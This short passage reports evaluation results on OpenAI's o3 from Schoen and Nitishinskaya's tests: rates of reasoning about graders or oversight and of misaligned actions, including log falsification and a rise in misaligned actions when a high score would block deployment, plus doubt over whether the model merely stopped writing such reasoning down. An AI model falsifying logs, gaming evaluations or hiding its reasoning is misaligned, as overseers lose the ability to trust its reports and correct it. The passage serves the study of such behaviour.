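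Safety training reduces the behaviour in some settings but not in others. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's log-falsification test, o3 reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9 per cent of cases at the late checkpoint and 2.7 per cent in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, such reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. OpenAI does not yet know whether the improvement in the first test came from better motives or from the model no longer writing such reasoning down. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.
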